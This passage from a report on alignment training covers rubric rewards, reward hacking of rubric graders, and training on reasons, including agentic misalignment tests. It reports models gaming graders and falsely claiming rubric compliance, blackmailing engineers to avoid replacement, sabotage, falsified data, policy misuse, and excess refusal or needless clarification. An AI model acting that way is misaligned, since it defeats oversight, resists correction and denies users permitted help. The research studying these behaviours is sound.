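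The objection is no reason to go back to votes, because choosing whom to ask and how to combine their answers is also a choice of norms, and a less visible one. Stating the norm in the record at least lets an outsider see it and object. In the painkiller records, the hospital wrote the instructions for the ward system and the pharmacy agent, the developer wrote those for the chatbot, and patients had no say in any of them.

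## Grading criteria written for each situation

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading responses to one prompt. Developers can use one to decide whether a particular reply is good enough and how much a small lapse matters, which a rule such as "no personal dosing advice" does not determine. Researchers use rubrics to test models and, increasingly since 2025, to produce the reward in reinforcement learning.

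### From criteria to a score

A rubric record holds a prompt $x$ and a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_i$, which is negative for a fault. The record needs no stored response, because the model writes its own during training. A grader, usually another language model, reads each response $y$ and marks every criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$). In the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as standard, the reward is the points earned divided by the most points available, with negative totals raised to zero:

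$$R(x,y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that grading a mathematics problem by its checkable answer is a special case of using a rubric, one with a single criterion. Longer rubrics extend the same training to questions that have no single right answer.

This rubric grades answers to a patient at home who asks a public chatbot how much painkiller is safe tonight. In answer A, the chatbot tells the patient to stay within the packet's maximum, count what they have already taken today, and ask a pharmacist if unsure. In answer B, it says that two more tablets are safe, warns that cold remedies can contain the same drug, and also mentions the pharmacist.

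| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the packet's maximum as the limit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to count earlier doses | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain the same drug | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Refers the patient to a pharmacist | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses plain words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names a personal dose without knowing the patient's weight, medicines or earlier doses | −10 | 0 | −10 |
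| Total, out of 25 | | 17 | 4 |
| Score | | 0.68 | 0.16 |

A preference label would record only that A beat B. The marked rubric also shows that B lost because of the personal dose, that A lacked the most valuable warning, and that an answer combining the good parts of both would score 1. The weights deduct five times as many points for a wrong dose as for clumsy wording, and two dangerous answers can both score zero. The criteria also reflect the context, since a rubric for the ward nurse would give points for the exact figure.

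However, someone has to choose the weights, and the data contain no evidence that 8 is the right value for the cold-remedy warning. The model also trains only on the total score, so it needs many graded attempts to learn which sentence in answer B lost ten points.

### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built on rubrics that doctors wrote. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the test's 5,000 health conversations partly with models and partly by having people try to make models fail. The 262 doctors who worked on the test came from 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation, and TechRound reports that each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

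GPT-4.1 does the grading. It agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is a reasonable but not very high standard for a grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared three newer models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, which the researchers describe as within the range of agreement between human experts. A model and a doctor could therefore easily disagree about one or two of the ten criteria for a typical conversation.

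*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' average scores on the full set doubled within a year, though their worst-case scores were a third lower. The 1,000 hardest conversations remain difficult. In late June 2026, the highest score for this subset on the leaderboard site LLM Reference was GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.1 out of 100, adjusted for length, but the site tracks only three models on it.

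HealthBench Professional is a newer set based on clinicians' own chats with AI. As of May 2026, the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.4 at 48.1, ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59.0 and the top system at 62.7. Answers written by physicians score 43.7. The models may give better answers than the physicians, or the rubrics may reward more thoroughness than physicians think an answer needs. GPT-5.4, one of the models being compared, also graded the physicians' answers.

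### Fooling the grader

A grader that agrees well with doctors on ordinary responses may still become unreliable when a model trains on its scores, because training also reinforces the responses that the grader overrates.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how quickly this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from an automated pipeline. In each field, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three newer models judged unmet.

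With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed a similar pattern. The medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving until training ended.

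The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a compound requirement. For example, it might credit a warning about cold remedies when the criterion also asked for advice to check their labels. In 35%, it credited something the response did not say, and in 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a general remark about medicine safety. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

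*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that, during training, increasingly claimed its responses satisfied the rubric when the derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight of its responses received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the model could learn nothing from their rubric scores on those prompts. Developers of leading models watch for related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded.

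### When the grading is right and the rubric is wrong

A rubric only approximates a good answer, so even a perfect grader would not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three newer models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader with those it gave before the training. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original's on 78% when they judged quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

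This is probably because 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was for criteria that required the grader to check for errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are more balanced, at 76% and 23%, but still favour inclusion, which may partly explain why physicians' answers score so low on its sister test.

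This evidence is limited because the link between the weights and the decline in quality is a correlation, the judges were all models, and the team ran each configuration once, on a small and fairly old model. But model judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is hard to dismiss.

Adding up the points creates another weakness. In the painkiller rubric, an answer that meets all five positive criteria but also names a personal dose loses 10 points and earns 15 of 25, a score of 0.60. A cautious answer that gives the packet limit in plain words and refers the patient to a pharmacist scores 0.48. Training on this rubric would favour the dangerous answer because its points from easy criteria make up for the penalty.

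### Proposed remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deals with the last problem by grouping criteria that must all be met. The developer could combine the packet limit (6 points) and the ban on a personal dose (a 10-point penalty) into one item worth 16 points, bringing the total to 35. The dangerous answer would then score 19/35, or 0.54, and the cautious one 22/35, or 0.63.

A grader can also quote the text that supports each mark. *OPD Before RL* used this method to regrade responses in which the model had claimed to meet the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins, so it can work alongside the other methods. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement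 Learning* (2026) gives graders biases to study how gaming develops, and provides an automated way to detect when a model exploits those biases.

Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no second grader. They show the model the rubric $C_j$ for each prompt, sample a response $o_j$, and compare the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that the model gives this response with and without the rubric:

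$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\ell(o_j \mid x_j) - \ell(o_j \mid x_j, C_j)\big].$$

A value near zero means that the model already answers much as it would if given the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the three newer models, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they did not signal when to stop.

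Better graders and quotations help when the grader misapplies a criterion, but they don't help penalise faults that the rubric omits. To address those, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights, or updating the rubrics as the model changes. They had not yet tested these suggestions in their own setup.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Most rubrics for training target the quality of an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used them to target character traits. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what might go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). They crossed these with twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. Given a description of one trait and one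 domain, a language model wrote a realistic conversation to test the trait, often through conflicting interests or pressure from the user. Each conversation came with criteria describing a good response and the failures to avoid.

In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The criteria require the assistant to retract the claim clearly, invent no citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check.

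The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with this data and compared the result with a baseline trained on the ordinary mix alone, using the same computing power. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. On 53 evaluations built independently of the dataset, on topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice, the model trained with the trait data did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

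Two more runs tested whether the training carried over between domains. One used only health conversations for the 5%, and the resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. Its score for avoiding cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. The other run left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved across ten evaluations of health and mental-health advice.

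In a control experiment, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. Without criteria for the traits, the conversations therefore taught the model little of what the evaluations measured.

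### Resistance to hostile prompts and harmful training

The team also put instructions in front of the conversation telling the model to play a particular character. These are average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations:

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
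| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions affected the trait model much less than the other model, while the helpful one raised both models' scores by about the same amount. But all five evaluations concern health, which was one of the training domains.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait model's HealthBench score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's 0.35. On three broader alignment evaluations, the trait model's score fell by only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. This looks like protection against emergent misalignment, which the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues did not provide. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the ordinary 95% of the mix might have provided the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have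 not isolated the source of the effect.

### How far this is evidence of good character

The researchers suggest that a few underlying tendencies may drive many kinds of aligned behaviour, but they found only weak evidence for this. The model has therefore not necessarily acquired a generally good character. They looked for such tendencies in 13 OpenAI models by checking whether those that ranked high on one alignment evaluation also ranked high on others. Across 33 evaluations, the average rank correlation was 0.107. Chance alone would almost always give less than 0.03, so the rankings are related, but a model's rank on one evaluation is a poor predictor of its rank on another. After adjusting for general capability, the average drops to 0.063.

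The training experiments are better evidence than these correlations, because changing one thing moved many scores. But much of the movement has more ordinary explanations. The trait model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. To show that refusals don't explain the results, the team looked only at prompts that both models answered, and found an average gain of 0.110 over 20 evaluations. However, seven of those 20 test the trained traits themselves. On the other 13 the average gain is 0.06, and for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning it is almost exactly zero. Refusing may have been the right response to many of the excluded prompts, so the gains there aren't necessarily false. But on some of the most worrying behaviours, the trait model was no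 better than the baseline when both answered.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait model did better on 14 of them, so its gains can't come only from recognising artificial tests. But its average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The trait model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, so part of its alignment improvement may come from being more competent or careful in general.

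Outsiders will find it hard to check these results because many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. Language models wrote the training conversations and graded many of the tests, so a preference common to OpenAI's models could raise scores in both training and testing. The researchers also concede that evaluations with different formats may depend on the same trait. For example, a test of deception in coding isn't entirely new to a model trained on truthfulness in medicine.

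The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that rewarding good conduct in one kind of conversation can improve conduct in many others. For the painkiller question, this is encouraging for a hospital that can't write a rubric for every drug and patient, though it would still have to decide which traits to reward. One of the fifteen, "anti-hierarchy governance", favours open criteria and a shared say in decisions over prestige and dominance. A hospital might want its pharmacy agent to apply that trait to staff meetings but not to prescriptions. Jagadeesh and colleagues leave the choice of values to wider public deliberation and present their traits as a starting point for research.

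## Teaching the reasons behind behaviour

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its pharmacy agent on a thousand logs in which the agent finds no valid prescription and stops to ask. An agent could produce those logs because it aims to protect patients, because it follows written procedure, or because it has merely learned to stop at an empty field. These agents behave differently only in new situations, such as when they receive a properly signed prescription for ten times the usual dose. The agent that aims to protect patients queries the prescription, and the other two place the order.

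Any set of examples fits more than one value, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination. Grading the agent's work doesn't remove it, because the model trains on a score, and a high score for stopping is consistent with all three aims. More logs of the same kind don't help either. To see why, treat training as a choice between two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that might lie behind the data $D$. By Bayes' rule,

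$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid D)}{P(v_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid v_1)}{P(D \mid v_2)}.$$

If both values make the logs equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many logs there are. Real training only loosely resembles this calculation, but the calculation shows two things a developer can do. The developer can collect examples where the two values lead to different behaviour, which requires knowing in advance where they differ. They can also change the starting odds by training the model on text that explains the reasons for the behaviour in the examples.

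### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried the second option. A model specification, or model spec, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The team wrote two specs for an imaginary model with particular tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these tastes by a preference for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture.

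The researchers generated synthetic documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences. The model trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training runs.

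A sceptic could object that the documents state the value outright, so the cheese conversations may have done nothing. But models that received the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese, generalised less well than models that received both. The Bayesian picture suggests why. Suppose that after the affordability documents the model gives 30% to affordability, 5% to America and 65% to neither, and that the cheese conversations are ten times as likely under either value as under neither. Training on them raises affordability to 72% and America only to 12%. Without the documents, starting from 5% each, both values would end at 26%. (These figures are invented.)

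Baines and colleagues used the same design with their fairness-minded and profit-minded dispatchers, and a small share of contrary examples was enough to override the documents. The method therefore works best when the later data is ambiguous rather than when it contradicts the documents.

### From cheese to blackmail

The main test of whether this matters outside toy examples is the agentic misalignment evaluation, which Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A model works as an email agent at a fictional company, with a goal to pursue. It learns from the messages that the company intends to replace it, and it has a chance to prevent this by doing something wrong. In the best-known version, the model can blackmail the engineer in charge over his affair, and models from several companies sometimes did so.

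Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation for this test. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify bad means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained the models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations that followed it. None of these conversations resembled the evaluation, in which the agent uses tools, works through a long series of emails and has to accept its own replacement to behave well.

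The baseline was a version of deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. The developer gives a model a request along with the developer's policy, and the model reasons in writing before answering. The developer then removes the policy from the record and fine-tunes on the request, reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without seeing it. The full method adds reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues left out. They ran their tests on two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba.

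| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combination of the two, shown in the last row. The combination left a tenth as much misconduct as the baseline in Qwen2.5, but half as much in Qwen3. Qwen3 already reasons in writing before it answers, which may be why it gained more from records that include reasoning. Leading models now do this too, so the Qwen3 column is probably the better guide to what a developer could expect.

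The documents also helped when the conversations contained no written reasoning. This could be useful for oversight, because developers read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, and training directly on that reasoning might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it does.

With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach a given rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed one-sixtieth as many without written reasoning and one-tenth as many with it. These ratios don't count the documents. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, the largest set Li and colleagues tried, 80,000 conversations, contains 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The documents are therefore most useful when good conversations are much harder to obtain than synthetic documents, as they would be if the hospital had its pharmacists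 write the conversations.

At the largest sizes, Qwen3 trained only on conversations with reasoning caught up, and both versions came close to zero. Either the documents mainly speed up what enough fine-tuning would teach anyway, or the test is too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out, and they ran this comparison only once.

The name *Model Spec Midtraining* is also slightly misleading for these results. In the paper's online discussion, a member of the team explained that the agentic tests applied the documents to models that had already been through instruction training, to see whether the method could help models already in use. Only the cheese experiment introduced the documents at the usual midtraining stage. One commenter thought the order could matter a great deal, because a base model has no identity yet and might learn the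 spec as a description of itself, while a model that already has an identity might learn it as a role to play. The team agreed with the concern but did not report a comparison of the two orders.

### Refusals with and without reasons

In the cheese experiment the reasons were in separate documents, but in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put them into the demonstrations. They were trying to remove agentic misalignment from Anthropic's own models, and they trace the problem mostly to safety data that was almost entirely chat. Kutasov also helped supervise the study by Li and colleagues, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence.

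The team first tried training on data similar to the test. It had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypot scenarios, staged situations in which a model can gain something by acting wrongly, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, about 30 million tokens in all, lowered its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% on three evaluations, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. This improvement is surprisingly small, given that every transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation.

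The researchers then generated new responses, using a system prompt to instruct the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They deleted this instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the model declined. The best version of the instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

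Two of the published excerpts show the difference. In one, produced without the instruction, an agent that inspects damaged ships could sabotage a rival system it considers unsafe. It spends most of its answer on why its own inspections are better, then declines in two sentences. In the other, produced with the instruction, an agent could alter its performance data to escape an unfair comparison. It concludes that this would be falsifying records and decides to document the problem, object to the criteria and go through proper channels. The two examples would be equivalent in a training set that recorded only the action.

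The gain might come from better responses in general rather than better reasons. As the closest thing to a check on this, the team tried selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model it used in reinforcement learning. That did even worse than the simple filter for refusals, but the check isn't decisive because the team thinks the preference model was unreliable in such situations.

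The researchers also trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misconduct more than training on the same responses without the instruction. The responses go against the instruction, unlike in inoculation prompting, so the model learns to behave well even when a prompt encourages misconduct.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

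Training on close copies of a test can lower the score without changing much else, and it makes the test less useful for spotting problems. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one published example, a security architect for a power grid faces fast automated attacks. Since an accidental blackout, staff have had to approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect wants to raise that threshold. The assistant declines to name a number, explaining that the choice belongs to people who know the grid and answer for it. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of the blackout, and suggests allowing small, reversible measures automatically while keeping human approval for larger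 ones. The pharmacy equivalent would be a nurse asking whether routine orders should skip the pharmacist's check at night.

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, its model spec for Claude, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the user's message, with a system prompt to go with it.
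4. Review the draft and improve it, for instance by removing details that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
5. Write a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this data did as well on the three evaluations as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts:

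| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Honeypots, declining | 15% |
| Honeypots, declining with reasons | 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | 19% |

The team's summary puts the result for advice at zero. The 1% here follows from its statement that step 6 made a nineteenfold difference.

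In the last row, advice without the final rewrite barely improved on no training at all, so changing the setting achieves little without carefully worked-out responses. A temporary instruction brought the rate down to 3% for the honeypots, but a similar instruction in step 5 left it at 19% for the advice. One plausible explanation is that a demonstration close to the test can work even if its reasons are rough, while a more distant one has only its reasons in common with the test. The rewrite may have changed what the assistant recommended as well as how it explained itself, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

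The model trained on advice also did better than the honeypot models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic trained two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiment with advice is better evidence than this comparison.

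After training on advice, a model facing the blackmail test would list its options, including blackmail, and reject blackmail as a violation of privacy and legitimate oversight. In one answer, the model concluded that operators ought to shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them. The reasons in the training data appeared in the replies users would see, because the team had switched off the model's private reasoning for these datasets.

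### Documents and stories about Claude

If advice works because it conveys the principles behind it, teaching those principles directly should also work. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It wrote documents of each subtype with access to the constitution, and a fresh copy of Claude then reviewed and rewrote them. Some documents deliberately criticised the constitution, because real discussion would include criticism. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

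The team also generated fiction. One set of 14 million tokens showed AIs acting in line with the constitution, and it reduced misconduct on its own even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Another set of about 12,000 stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure what made the stories work, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

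Training on a large collection of documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. This result isn't comparable with the one for advice, which looks much stronger, because the document experiments began from a base model that then received only generic chat data, and they measured only blackmail.

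To test whether the document format matters, Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content, lightly reworded. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations, but they were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas conversations full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up.

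The team found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This suggests that the models did not just learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. But they had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve all three scores even if recall had no effect on behaviour.

There is also direct evidence that the adoption is incomplete. Models answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The gap remained after fine-tuning on good responses, and Anthropic found it even in Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers take both results as signs that a model can understand Claude's character well without fully identifying with it. A hospital's agent might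 likewise describe perfectly how the hospital's agent would act, yet act differently itself.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the advantage of training on the constitution documents would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The advantage lasted and combined well with the later training. However, the reinforcement learning environments were aimed at harmlessness, which the constitution also encourages. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a scoring system that rewarded it for doing so.

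### Attempts outside Anthropic

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people at Anthropic, using evaluations that Anthropic designed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document setting out the traits it wanted, and had a stronger Gemini model use it to produce synthetic documents and advice-style conversations. The team then ran four tests that differed from this training data: agentic misalignment, a therapy session with a deluded client, tasks with strong pressure to break constraints, and a five-turn conversation with another model that tried to provoke lapses.

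Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on the documents improved results on most, and often added to the effect of the conversations. These results are useful confirmation from a competitor, but they come from an informal update, and one of the four tests was Anthropic's.

The Google DeepMind team had far more trouble with the documents than Anthropic's account would suggest. It spent many weeks without a positive result, and its early attempts often damaged the model's basic abilities. Some of that damage could be mistaken for good behaviour, because a model that can no longer use its tools can't misuse them. Here too, the first models trained on documents could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

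The team also found underdetermination in its own data. To teach the model good judgement about when to act alone, the team generated examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear request. Each example was reasonable, but the model began to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Nothing in the data distinguished "ask when the request is unclear" from "always ask". The researchers now have a model scan whole batches for patterns that nobody would notice in a single example. They also suspect, but have not tested, that a document works better when it explains how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them.

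*Alignment midtraining for animals*, a study by the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, casts doubt on how long such effects last. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work and linked it to being a helpful, honest and harmless AI. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The effect extended to compassion for people, whom the documents didn't cover.

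The comparison is uneven because the documents contained 5.12 million training tokens, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they compared two whole procedures rather than just two formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test, so its grades may be biased towards reasoning like its own. The documents also avoided moral argument, so the study tests whether documents can instil a value rather than whether giving reasons helps.

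The advantage vanished after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction samples. But Tice and colleagues saw little drift after far more unrelated training, and Anthropic's effect survived a round of generic chat data. The quantity of documents may explain the difference, since Anthropic used about sixty times as many tokens and Tice and colleagues a thousand times as many. It can't be the only factor, because in OpenAI's larger model the effect of 340 million tokens barely extended beyond questions that resembled the documents. A developer who relies on this method would need to measure the effect again after every later stage of training.

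### What the specification should contain

Developers have mostly argued on philosophical grounds about whether the spec should list rules, explain them, or do both. Some argue that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't cover. Others argue that values are too vague to constrain a model in strange situations, and that a longer list of explicit rules would cover more of those situations.

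Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons behind each rule, and one expanded the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the spec with reasons. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens about each spec. Adding either reasons or subrules lowered misconduct on the agentic misalignment tests. It also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For example, a pharmacy agent might cite its duty to protect patients as grounds for locking out the administrator who has come to replace it.

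| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons worked better than subrules against this habit, which makes sense because a rule is harder to twist when it states its purpose. But the experiment covers only five rules, all about one kind of temptation, so it gives little guidance on rules like dosing limits, where a precise figure may be more useful than understanding why overdoses are dangerous.

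Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution focuses mainly on cultivating judgement and values that a model can apply in context. Anthropic told the model that reviewed the synthetic documents that the constitution leaves room to engage with ambiguous situations, and warned that refusing to engage is often worse.

OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on explicit rules, but the company revised it on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised spec groups its guidance under faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following the norms of the relevant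 profession, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the older text already contained these principles and that the new arrangement is meant to explain why the model should act as it does.

In some of the new examples, the right response depends on the purpose of an instruction. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later wants a chocolate dessert, the model should ask once whether they mean to make an exception, and then order it. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, although a rule that mentioned only sweets would treat both orders the same way.

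Other examples set limits that good intentions don't override. In one, a user tells the model to use any means necessary to get a $150 flight-change fee waived, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

The Spec still ranks OpenAI above developers and developers above users, but the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the level that only OpenAI can set to a default that users can explicitly override. This matters for agents because their side effects can affect people outside the conversation.

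In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi argues that the spec's five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The blogger thinks the gap between the two documents has, if anything, widened, and that it was a mistake to remove sections on loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. If the company trains on documents about the Spec, or on conversations built from its examples, the choice of examples will matter. The main complaint from thezvi is that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, because several considerations favour the same response. Like the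 cheese conversations, such examples don't show which value should take priority when values conflict.

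## Whose judgements the data records

A developer can decide which values take priority by writing a specification. If the developer collects judgements instead, the judges make part of that decision, so the developer has to choose who the judges are.

### How judges enter the data

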